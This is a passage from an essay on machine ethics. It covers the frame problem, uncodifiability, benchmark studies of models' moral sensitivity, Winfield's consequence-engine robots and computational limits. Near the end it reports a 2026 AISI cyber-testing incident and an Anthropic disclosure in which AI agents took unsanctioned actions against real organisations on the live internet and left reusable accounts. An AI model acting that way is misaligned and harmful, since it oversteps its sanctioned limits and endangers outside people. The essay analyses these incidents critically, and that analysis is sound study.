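A single default rule, that actions change nothing unless there is evidence that they do, would replace all 9,850. Conclusions drawn from this rule must be withdrawn when there is an exception, such as when moving an object into a pot of paint changes its color. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

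Early versions failed on very simple stories. In the Yale shooting problem, somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. A program that assumes as few changes as possible may conclude that the man dies. But it may also conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the man survived, since that story requires no more changes than the first. Later logics avoid this mistake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

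### The wider problem

The wider frame problem is how to determine which facts bear on a decision without checking all of them. The encyclopedia gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. This changes the cup's location but not the room's temperature, and if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with a small database could check every fact after every action, but one with as much general knowledge as a person could not. Most programs built on explicit rules update only the facts their task concerns, so a robot running one would lose track of the spoon.

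Limiting the robot to relevant facts is difficult because relevance depends on what the robot is doing. Taking out the cup matters when the robot is making tea because it can now fill the cup, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, the same action matters because it uncovers part of the shelf. Designers could list what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise its context from features that are relevant only within some wider context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. The care robot faces it too. The daughter's threats are relevant if the message is a question of privacy, but the robot may need to consider the threats to recognise that privacy is at stake.

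Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Fast searching doesn't remove this difficulty. In a fraction of a second, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody has to think of searching for those two words. Similarly, the care robot could retrieve every record about the daughter, but only if something prompted it to look for her.

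Some philosophers, including Lormand (1998) in *Frame Problem*, think the wider problem is only superficially related to the original technical one. This view has some support, since solving the technical problem did little to solve the wider one. A good default rule lets a robot infer that a spoon stays where it is unless something moves it, but doesn't help the robot decide whether to consider the spoon.

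The wider problem of relevance doesn't arise in a bounded case, because somebody has already fixed the list of relevant features. MedEthEx scores a refusal of treatment on three duties, so it cannot take into account whether the patient's daughter can be trusted. Critics of older AI made the same point about its successes, which came in chess and in small artificial worlds where researchers knew in advance everything that could matter.

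### Moral principles without exceptions

In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) start from the view that thinking consists of applying programmable rules to mental representations. Decades of work based on that view have not solved the frame problem, yet people usually manage to consider what is relevant. Horgan and Timmons argue this is evidence that no system of general principles without exceptions captures all of morality, and that people don't need such a system to master it.

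The claim about what people need is the safer of the two. A child can catch a ball without solving any equations, even though exact equations describe its flight. Similarly, people might judge cases without consulting principles even if some very long principle fitted every correct judgement. The frame problem is evidence about how people think and bears only indirectly on the structure of morality.

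Machine ethics could still be viable if both claims are true. Horgan and Timmons accept that principles can capture part of morality, and the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn replies that machine ethics requires no more than that. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) similarly consider rule-based methods best suited to limited domains whose contexts designers can predict.

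Misselhorn's reply is convincing as long as the machine stays within the part of morality that its principles cover. "Never tell relatives about a competent patient's refusal" is a reasonable principle on most mornings, but it may need an exception if the daughter is about to drive her mother to an operation that would be dangerous without the tablet. The robot would have to connect the tablet with the operation to recognise that its principle no longer settles the matter, so the problem of relevance returns in cases that its principles don't cover.

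### Uncodifiability and moral sensitivity

Philosophers doubted that rules could capture morality long before anyone tried to program it. John McDowell argued that however carefully people write a moral code, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Stuart Hampshire stressed that no description of a situation is ever complete. For example, a woman's refusal could be described as her third this week, her first since her daughter visited, and a snub to a nurse she dislikes, and an observer could always add more.

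Martha Nussbaum drew on Aristotle to explain why rules written in advance fall short. New kinds of situations keep arising, and the right response depends on context, as a good joke does. Some things that matter also occur only once, such as the relationship between a particular mother and daughter.

On this view, people manage because they have moral sensitivity, the skill of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant and in what way. They acquire it through upbringing and experience, and often can't fully explain what they are responding to. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient's refusal is out of character before she can say what seems odd about it.

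Joris Graff applies these ideas to machines that follow fixed rules. Such a machine responds only to the features its rules mention, so it is too rigid for a situation in which something new matters. Its designers can add a rule after each failure, as GenEth adds a feature when two of its cases contradict each other, but they can only do so once somebody has noticed the failure. (His argument about learning from examples is separate.)

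Defenders of rules can reasonably reply that a few general features may cover any number of particular ones. A rule about the colour of tablets is unnecessary, because the colour matters only if it leads the woman to refuse by mistake, and MedEthEx already has a score for autonomy. This answers the claim that the list of duties would have to be endless, but the problem of how to assign the scores remains, because no finite list covers everything that could make a refusal less than autonomous. With MedEthEx, a person has to recognise that a change of supplier is one of those things.

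If the uncodifiability thesis ruled out moral judgment by any finite procedure, it might rule it out for people as well as machines. A trained neural network is a finite set of instructions, and it may be possible to describe a human brain as one too. The thesis is more plausible as a claim about codes that people can write down and apply mechanically. Read that way, it counts against purely top-down designs but leaves open what a learning system can do.

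Jonathan Dancy's particularism goes further. He holds that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her, but not if she stole it from a library. A person can accept uncodifiability and reject particularism, for instance by holding that pain always counts against an action even though no code lists everything else that matters.

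Uncodifiability and particularism imply different failures. If uncodifiability is true, a rule-based machine will fail when something relevant turns up that its rules don't mention. If particularism is true, the machine can fail even when its list of features is complete, because it may count a feature in the wrong direction. MedEthEx is open to this second failure because it never counts a larger benefit against an action. In a bounded case, designers can fix this fairly easily with a table of every combination of features, which lets the effect of one feature depend on the others. The table can't include features that nobody has thought of, so it doesn't prevent the first failure.

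### People miss things too

People also overlook relevant facts, and they often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as every novice chess player does. The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that this makes the frame problem less threatening, because a machine that sometimes stops thinking too early is no more irrational than a person. Fodor replied that human limits don't explain how to set a machine's limits, because a machine that ignores most of its information still has to ignore the right parts.

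Fodor's reply is sound if the aim is to explain how thinking works. But a hospital choosing between a robot and a tired nurse needs to know which of them misses more of what matters morally, because nobody can offer it perfect moral sensitivity.

The hospital should also consider whether different carers make the same mistakes. If two nurses each overlook a certain sign of confusion one time in 20, and their oversights are independent, both will miss it one time in 400. Two copies of the same robot would probably miss it in the same cases, so robots could make fewer mistakes than nurses and still leave more of them uncorrected.

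### What language models changed

In 2017 Charisi and colleagues wrote that an artificial agent has no common-sense understanding unless somebody programs it in. They cited a puzzle called Cake or Death, in which an agent is unsure whether killing people or baking them a cake is the ethical choice. Researchers had tried to supply common sense by hand. In the best-known attempt, Cyc, begun in 1984, people entered everyday facts in logical form. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes Cyc's results as rather unimpressive given the huge resources that went into it.

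Language models acquired much of this knowledge by learning to predict text. They can explain why cake is better than death, that an infection can make an elderly person suddenly confused, and that relatives sometimes pressure old people over money. Moor's objection that machines lack common sense is therefore no longer true in general.

Philosophers first posed the wider frame problem for machines that selected sentences from a database by explicit rules. A language model instead processes everything in its prompt together, and how much one word affects the result depends on the other words, in ways the model learned during training. Some philosophers argue that the problem of relevance arises for neural networks too. They may be right, since nothing guarantees that a network will give weight to the right facts, but researchers can now measure how often it does.

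The old charge that machines lack background knowledge needs restating. A model's training text may contain a great deal about families in general but nothing about this one. It wouldn't include, for example, what the daughter said in her mother's kitchen last Sunday. Training a larger model on more text wouldn't help, because nobody wrote her words down. The care robot would have to get such facts from records, from its own earlier visits or by asking, and all of these have gaps. Busy staff record only what they think is worth writing down. A robot that arrived last week has only a week of observations. The daughter can describe the family's history, but she has an interest in what the robot concludes.

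When the robot is given more facts, it also has more to choose from. If staff write three notes a day about the woman, they will have written 5,475 after five years. Most will be about meals, sleep and blood pressure, but a note from four years ago may record that she wants the staff to speak to her son about her health and never to her daughter. Even a model that can process all the notes at once still has to give that one enough weight.

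### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability using short stories. It covered five skills: identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, combining the reasons into a conclusion, and recognising what further information would help. The six models tested were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

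In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 vignettes from published research. The models and a group of people without training in philosophy named up to five relevant features of each vignette, divided 100 points among them by importance, and answered questions about the other skills. Then 590 assessors compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each skill.

Kilov and colleagues converted these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise contests. The human answers score 0. If a model's score is *β*, the estimated probability that an assessor prefers its answer to the human one is *e*^*β*/(1 + *e*^*β*). GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying features, which gives a probability of about 58%.

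In one of these vignettes, a technology reviewer with a large following receives a product that she finds "subpar and potentially harmful to users". She must decide whether to criticise it publicly or stay silent to keep her relationship with the company. Every fact in the story matters, and the wording shows how. Kilov and colleagues call such features pre-highlighted. The writer leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather, uses verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ends with a direct question. Readers also assume that a storyteller mentions only what matters, which the care robot can't assume about the signal from its microphone.

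The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on an unpublished collection of stories. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and add irrelevant details, and an expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12 results. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The story includes recent rain, a passing train, barking dogs and Ethan's height. It never uses the word "neglect", but it describes three thin children, holes in their clothes and objects covering the floors. Ethan reports what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else.

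This time 586 assessors compared the answers. The table converts every statistically significant score into the probability that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to the human one.

| Skill | Published vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying features | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek 54%, Claude 53% | DeepSeek 47%, Gemini 45%, Claude 41% |
| Weighing features | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 54% | Gemini 46%, Claude 42% |
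| Explaining why they matter | GPT-4o 54% | No significant differences |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 55% | No significant differences |
| Recognising missing information | DeepSeek 55%, Llama 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 54% | Gemini better than people (score not given in the text) |

No model did significantly worse than people on any skill when tested on the published vignettes. On the new scenarios, half of the models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and none were significantly better. The models still explained their reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people, so their weakness seems to have been in describing the situation.

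Calling this a "reversal" overstates the differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop, from 53% to 41%, so assessors would still prefer its list of features to the human one about four times in ten. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 remained roughly level with people.

The human answers also had an advantage, because Kilov and colleagues chose the best of four to six for each published vignette but used each model's first answer. They selected the human answers to the new scenarios in the same way. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive than it looks and their failure in the second less damning.

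The cause of the change is also unclear. The second experiment used unfamiliar stories, unmarked features, irrelevant details and a new set of human answers, and any of these could have affected the scores. Since the scores are relative, better human answers alone would have made the models look worse. Testing the same stories with and without the irrelevant details would have separated some of these causes.

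For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues also recruited 12 professional moral philosophers and used answers from nine of them. The philosophers did not differ significantly from the other people on any skill. They had the highest score for reaching conclusions, but an assessor would prefer a philosopher's answer to that of a person without training only about 52% of the time. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't improve moral sensitivity, which would fit McDowell's view that this sensitivity comes from upbringing and experience. Or perhaps assessors without such training don't recognise the improvement. In a typical comparison, about 73% of assessors chose the majority's answer, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

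### Tests on newer models

The study appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, when the newest model in it was well over a year old. In the same month, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of eight contemporary models and reached a more optimistic conclusion.

Kilov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write short moral stories and selected 1,000 of them, covering 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in four social settings. They then added three kinds of noise to the stories: the emotional stories that Shaw and colleagues had used as distractors, irrelevant detail, and an unrelated conversation. Each model listed the morally relevant features of the original and noisy versions. To compare the two lists, the researchers used an embedding, which turns a text into a series of numbers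 so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

This method doesn't require anyone to decide which features are correct. If the noise is irrelevant, a sensitive model should list the same features with and without it. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but for all eight models the lists stayed similar enough in meaning to pass the researchers' threshold.

This is good evidence that these models can resist distraction, but weaker evidence that they would do well on the 2025 scenarios. A model would pass even if it overlooked the same feature in both versions, so Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier studies to show that models do well on stories without noise. The selection also favoured stories that scored highly on a dictionary of moral words, and the added details dilute those words without removing them. The 2025 scenarios were difficult partly because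 they had no such words to mark what mattered.

Comparing whole lists for similarity can also miss an important omission. If the care robot lists five considerations on a quiet morning and only four of the same ones on a noisy morning, the lists may be very similar even though the missing item is the woman's request for privacy.

Results from Shaw and colleagues also suggest that larger models are harder to distract. They used 250 long posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. After an unpleasant story, the small model Gemma 3 4B became about seven percentage points more likely to blame everyone involved. The stories had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4.1's verdicts.

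Researchers have to judge relevance themselves to make such tests. Shaw and colleagues left out stories about events such as a death in the family, because bereavement could excuse someone from ordinary duties. Kilov and colleagues deliberately added some details that would matter morally in other circumstances, and had two experts check a sample to confirm that they didn't matter in these stories. The experts agreed almost completely on the first 30. Their agreement suggests the test is sound, but it also means that people could easily tell what was irrelevant in these stories.

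### Features nobody foresaw

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues argue in *Position* (August 2026) that existing tests share this kind of limit. Nobody has a general method for identifying the relevant features of a situation, so benchmark designers test models on features they have anticipated. Kierans and colleagues audited well-known benchmarks and credited only a few, including *MoReBench*, with even partly testing whether a model can identify relevant features.

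The criticism applies clearly to *MoReBench*, whose experts wrote their criteria before any model answered. A model that raised a good point the experts hadn't considered would get no credit for it. The 2025 experiments are less vulnerable, because assessors compared free answers and could reward points they hadn't expected. But whoever wrote each story had still chosen which details to include, such as the thin children and the holes in their clothes.

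Staff on a ward don't know in advance which of 5,475 notes will matter. A more realistic test would give a model the unedited records of real cases, up to the day before some overlooked fact turned out to be important, and count how often the model flagged that fact. Researchers would need the same count for nurses who read the same records. They would also need cases in which nothing important was hidden, since a model could find every crucial note by flagging all of them.

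Even the fullest records would lack some facts. Recognising missing information was one of the models' better skills in the 2025 experiments, and four of the six did it significantly better than people on the published vignettes. The care robot could use that skill and ask the woman whether she wants her daughter to know before it sends any message.

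## Deciding while the situation changes

When a care robot asks a woman a question, her situation can change before she answers. Suppose she refuses her tablet and the robot decides to ask again in an hour. It has to predict how the delay will affect her, because no sensor can measure that yet. She may also refuse more firmly if it keeps asking. Information can arrive late, as when a nurse gives her the tablet at seven but doesn't record it until nine. Each action also affects the next choice, since a robot that has annoyed her all morning will find it harder to persuade her in the evening.

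EthEl, the Andersons' reminder system, mostly avoided the problem of deciding while the situation changes, because a doctor specified in advance how quickly harm would develop after a missed dose. A robot that moves among people has to make its own predictions, quickly enough to act on them before the situation changes.

### A robot that simulates its next move

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which he calls a consequence engine. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu explain that the robot simulates each possible action and scores the danger to itself and to others from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground.

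| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead right and bumps into her, because a collision has a danger score of 4 and a fall has a score of 10.

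Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, and a second e-puck stood in for the person. This proxy human could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it did steer around obstacles, so the first robot could turn it aside by getting in its way. A motion-tracking system supplied both robots' positions, and the researchers gave the first robot the hole's location. That robot therefore had to perceive almost nothing, and its environment was dynamic but not open.

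The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed. In half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to follow 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each. It then started again from the robots' actual positions. It assumed that the robot standing in for a human would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed.

On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When another robot acted as a proxy human, the first robot left its path, headed the proxy off and then returned to its own goal, also in every run. The researchers then added a second proxy human, the same distance from the hole as the first.

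### Dithering

Winfield's *On internal models part 2* (2014) reports 33 runs with two proxy humans. The robot saved one of them in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 (42%), it saved neither, although it had time to save at least one.

Videos of the failures showed the robot setting off towards one proxy human, turning towards the other and arriving too late for either. Winfield told Create Digital, an engineering magazine, that this happened because the robot recalculated the consequences of all its actions from scratch every half second and could change its decision each time. It had no record of having already started a rescue, and its rule gave it no way to choose between two people in equal danger. Chance differences in where and when the robots started sometimes broke the tie, which is why the robot succeeded as often as it did.

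The same thing happened with Naos, the small humanoid robots that the Andersons had also used. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports that in three of five trials the robot started towards one proxy human and then switched to the other.

No moral theory supports this behaviour. Almost everyone agrees that saving one person is better than saving none, and the robot's rule never favoured saving nobody. Each half-second decision was defensible, but their combined result was that the robot saved nobody.

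One solution is a rule for breaking ties. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left this out because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom a robot rescues. That is a good reason not to write a rule that prefers some kinds of people to others, but a weaker reason not to have the robot choose at random. Few ethicists would object to a random choice when the two people are in equal danger and delay may kill both.

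The robot could also be given a memory of its decisions. In slides for a workshop, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) trace the indecision to the robot being "in effect, memoryless", but they consider it just as bad for the robot to remember its first decision and stick to it. If the first proxy human stopped by itself, a robot that never reconsidered would keep driving towards it while the other one fell in.

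A designer could compromise by letting the robot switch only when the alternative is better by a margin large enough to cover the time lost in turning round. Somebody would have to choose that margin, because the robot would still switch back and forth if it were too small and would stay on course despite good reasons to change if it were too large.

Starting from scratch also has an advantage that a fix should preserve. The proxy humans didn't travel in perfectly straight lines, so the simulator's predictions were always slightly wrong. But it restarted from the real positions every half second, so these errors never built up.

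### Predicting someone who is also predicting

The proxy humans ignored the robot until they were about to hit it, but real people watch a robot and adjust to what they expect it to do. Winfield tried a simple version of this by having two robots approach each other, each with a consequence engine and each assuming that the other would go straight. In four of five runs, they passed without difficulty. In the fifth, both turned into each other's path at once and did the awkward dance that strangers do on a pavement before getting past.

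Each robot's prediction was wrong because the other had made the same prediction. A better simulator might include the other robot's simulator, but that simulator would have to include the first, and so on. People usually avoid this problem by signalling to each other. Winfield's team also tried signalling, with a robot that called out "danger!" to a proxy human. If the proxy replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified it from irresponsible to responsible and stopped intervening.

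The care robot could often learn what the woman intends more accurately, and with less computation, by asking her than by simulating her. But a confused patient may say she understands, so the robot would still have to judge how much to rely on her answer.

### Harmless moves that leave only bad options

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to a similar rule. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid, with a hole in the centre and a robot and two people along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

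They proved that whenever the robot believed either person was in danger and had a safe path to that person, that person never fell into the hole. Yet the second person still fell in with a probability of about 72%.

The trouble came from the robot's first move. Nobody was in danger yet, so the robot went to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. The second person then approached the hole, which lay between that person and the robot. There was no safe path, so the proof's condition was not met and the robot could do nothing.

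The 72% figure can't be applied to real robots, because the grid was crude and the robot always started with the same move. But its cause applies more generally. As Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, the engine simulates one action at a time, so it can't detect that an action will leave it with only bad options. A care robot with the same limit might reasonably accept a refusal at nine, eleven and one, then have no good option at five because the pharmacy has closed and the doctor has gone home.

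### The cost of looking further ahead

The obvious remedy is to simulate sequences of actions. With five options at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences. Winfield's simulator handled about 60 actions a second. Even if simulating a whole sequence took no longer than simulating one action, checking them all would take about 45 hours.

Looking even one step further ahead would have been too slow for the e-puck. With 30 actions to consider at each step, it would have to check 900 pairs, which would take 15 seconds. A proxy human travels about a metre in that time.

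A computer a million times faster would get through the ten-step sequences in a sixth of a second, but would need 18 days for the twenty-step ones. These figures also leave out other people's responses. If one person could respond to each of the robot's actions in either of two ways, the ten steps would produce 10 billion possible histories.

Designers have ways to avoid checking every possible action. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the later version of the consequence engine, which ran on the Naos and tested only a sample of the possible actions. Sampling is quick, but it can miss the only action that would have worked.

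Programmers can also reduce the computation by using the fact that many sequences lead to the same place. If a robot on a grid of 25 squares has five possible moves, it can find the best ten-step route by comparing at most 25 × 5 × 10 = 1,250 moves, because how it reached a square doesn't affect what it should do next. Morally, though, history often matters. A robot that promised the woman to come back at noon has an obligation that a robot in the same corridor without such a promise does not. The program must then treat these as separate situations, and each such yes-or-no fact can double the number of situations. With 20 such facts, the 1,250 comparisons could become 1.3 billion, far more than the number of sequences the method was meant to avoid checking.

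### Which moral theories are affected

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023) asks which problems posed by moral theories are too hard for any computer. Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size, *n*. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable if it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no procedure solves every case, however long it runs.

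Stenseke illustrates the difference with a salad bar. Choosing every ingredient you like takes one check per ingredient. But ingredients can clash, and finding the best combination may mean comparing all 2ⁿ - 1 possible salads from n ingredients. With 30 ingredients and one salad a second, that takes 34 years. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke's text gives 37 billion years for 60, which seems to be a mistake.) A robot choosing which of 60 ward tasks to do might have to compare just as many combinations if doing one task changed the value of the others.

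He finds difficulties in all three of the main families of moral theory:

- **Consequentialism**, which judges actions by their results, requires an agent to compare combinations of actions, infer causes from uncertain evidence and plan in surroundings that change and are only partly visible.
- **Deontology**, which judges actions by duties and rules, looks cheaper, because checking a plan for lies takes a single pass. The costs return when rules are very general, when the right act depends on what others will do, or when a program must reason in an expressive logic or work out what moral terms mean.
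- **Virtue ethics**, which centres on good character, becomes a problem of learning from experience in Stenseke's treatment, and learning has its own demands for time and examples.

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He sees advantages in hybrids that combine rules with reasoning about consequences. Rules can reduce the number of sequences a machine has to evaluate. If they exclude two of the five options at each of ten steps, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences remain, less than 1% of the original 5¹⁰.

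The conclusion is about following these theories perfectly, mostly in the worst case. A problem that is intractable in general can still be easy in the cases a particular robot meets. MedEthEx had only 18 cases, so complexity was never an obstacle there. If human brains are subject to the same limits on computation, as Stenseke suggests they may be, people can't follow these theories perfectly either.

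### Why approximation is only a partial reply

Algorithms can quickly find approximate solutions to many problems that take too long to solve exactly. An approximation algorithm, in the strict sense, comes with a proof that its answer is always within a certain distance of the best one. Most hospitals would be satisfied with a robot guaranteed to achieve at least 90% of the greatest possible benefit on a ward.

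Stenseke concentrates on exact solutions partly because moral theories require them. A strict utilitarian holds that the second-best action is wrong. That seems a poor reason to reject a robot that does nearly as much good as possible, since no person does more.

Approximation is a more serious problem for prohibitions. If a robot must never force a tablet on anyone, complying in nine cases out of ten isn't close to obeying. Designers can often avoid this problem by checking prohibitions exactly and approximating the rest, but only where the check takes little computation. A robot can easily check "Never force a tablet on her" before acting, but checking "Never do anything that leads to her being forced" still requires long predictions.

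For some problems, even a good approximation is intractable. And a guarantee, like a formal proof, covers only what the program's model includes.

### How errors accumulate

A robot that works all day makes many decisions, so a high success rate on each may not be enough. If each decision has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 of 100 decisions are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of getting all 100 right, the robot would need to be right about 99.95% of the time.

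Errors are often not independent. Suppose a fault affects the robot on one day in a hundred and makes all 100 of that day's decisions wrong. The robot is still right 99% of the time, and 99 days out of 100 are now faultless. But the mistakes all fall on the same day, when staff have the least chance of correcting them one by one.

A mistake can also make later ones more likely. If the robot wrongly records that the woman has taken her tablet, its next decisions rely on a false record. If its reliability fell from 99% to 90% after a first error at the tenth decision, it would make about nine more errors by the hundredth.

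If the robot or a nurse catches nine errors in ten before they do any harm, the chance of getting through 100 decisions without a harmful one rises from 37% to about 90%. This works only if the mistakes are visible and reversible, as a missed vitamin tablet usually is. Winfield's robot could correct its course every half second, but once a proxy human had reached the hole, it was too late.

### Crash choices under uncertainty

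A car about to crash has only probabilities to work with, unlike the machine at the trolley switch. Create Digital reports an example from Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, in which a car can either hit an animal on the road or swerve. Hitting the animal kills it and has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of hurting the driver. Swerving saves it but raises that chance to 1 in 100,000.

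Swerving adds nine in a million to the driver's risk, so a car that always swerved would hurt one extra driver for about every 111,000 animals it saved. Moore argued that somebody has to write that number into the software. The number also depends on the estimated risks. If a wet road raised the risk of swerving to 1 in 1,000, the trade would be one driver for about 1,000 animals, and a car that hadn't detected the rain would make that trade even though nobody had chosen it.

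The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car for crashes differs from the trolley problem in three ways. The person at the switch decides alone and on the spot, considering only a few facts, whereas engineers, companies and lawmakers decide in advance and can consider anything relevant. The trolley problem also sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which carmakers cannot do. Finally, it assumes the outcomes are known, whereas people deciding how a car should handle crashes must weigh risks.

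Geoff Keeling, another philosopher, defended the use of trolley cases in 2020. He argued that they are useful because their simplicity isolates the moral considerations that should guide a car's design, though he didn't claim that real crashes resemble them. Engineers still need to know how to weigh those considerations after they have estimated the probabilities.

Moore's example partly supports Keeling, because perfect estimates would give the figure of 111,000 animals but wouldn't settle whether that is enough to justify an injured driver. It is harder to see how some trolley verdicts apply to cars. Most people think it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, yet they accept that every car journey puts bystanders at a small risk of death for other people's convenience. A prohibition on using someone as a means doesn't settle how an engineer should treat a 1 in 100,000 chance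 of hitting him. Nyholm and Smids are therefore right that designers can't copy a verdict from a trolley case into a car, though designers may learn from it what to weigh.

Martins Martinho Bessa found that self-driving car companies appear to favour designs with the lowest risk of liability, which rely on traffic rules and on avoiding collisions. This is reasonable if most crashes come from failures to see or predict. But following the rules and braking in the lane is still a policy for crashes, and it involves a choice about who bears the remaining risk.

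### Software agents on the live internet

Language models that act as software agents also face changing situations, since each step they take affects what they can do next. In late July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity challenge when its staff detected unusual data leaving its systems. AISI (2026) reports that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In 10 of 122 attempts at the challenge, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

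Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took none, so the average of 8% of runs is a poor guide to any one model's behavior. The attempts failed, and AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), states that no harm resulted as far as the institute knows.

According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so they had not broken out of a closed system. In some cases the agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so one run could change the options open to the next. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* adds that neither model is commercially available in the form AISI tested. The rate may therefore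 be very different in ordinary use.

Anthropic had made a similar disclosure on 30 July, when it said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency. The word "misconfigured" suggests that the testers had not meant the models to reach anyone outside the tests.

Whether these were failures of moral judgement depends partly on whether the models' reasoning treated the setting as a closed exercise. AISI's wording, that the activity was directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", is compatible with such a mistake but doesn't establish one. Internet access doesn't rule the mistake out, since a test can include a simulated internet. An agent whose reasoning described a real company as part of a game misdescribed the situation, as the Cruise car's software did when it classified the collision as a lateral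 one. The agent's moral judgement was wrong if its reasoning described the company as real and it went ahead anyway.

Another possibility is that the agent never considered who might be harmed. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The name suggests a genie that grants a wish literally, by means the wisher would never have allowed. Such an agent would pursue its task without weighing anything against it, and its conduct would be better evidence that it lacks moral sensitivity than that it reasons badly about morality.

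Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the challenge in a sealed copy of the internet and varying only the evidence that the targets are real. An agent that had misunderstood the setting should stop once the evidence is clear.

Honestly mistaking a real person for part of an exercise would not excuse much. The threshold for braking also applies here. If attacking a real person is 99 times as bad as needlessly giving up on an exercise, an agent should hold back whenever the chance that the person is real is above 1%. An agent with a live connection would need very good evidence to put the chance below 1%, and it could usually stop and ask the people running the test.

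## Keeping the domain limited and handing over the remaining cases

A machine can stop and ask as a last resort when it meets a case it can't handle, but engineers traditionally tried to prevent such cases. Fisher and colleagues explain that engineers either ran a machine in a strictly controlled environment, as with automated trains and factory robot arms, or gave it very little power to affect its surroundings, as with robot floor cleaners. Neither strategy suits a care robot, which shares a room with its patient and must be able to do things for her to be useful.

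Designers can also have people describe each case before it reaches the machine, as MedEthEx's users do. If the nurses fill in a form for the care robot, the robot gets only the information that the form has a box for. If the woman is refusing because her daughter has threatened to sell her house, the nurse can tick "not fully autonomous" but can't record that the daughter is the wrong person to call.

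A narrow domain also saves computation. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) distinguishes moral breadth, the range of beings that an agent treats as morally relevant, from moral depth, the amount of inference it needs to evaluate how they affect one another. An agent with limited resources has to trade one for the other. A robot that considers only the woman and her nurse has one pair to evaluate, while a robot that considers 20 people on the ward has 190. The narrower robot can spend more computation on its one pair, but it will overlook the other 18 people even when its decision affects them.

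### Graff's test for a suitable domain

Joris Graff sets two conditions for a domain that suits a machine. Designers must be able to list nearly all the morally relevant features and codify the relevance of each without exceptions.

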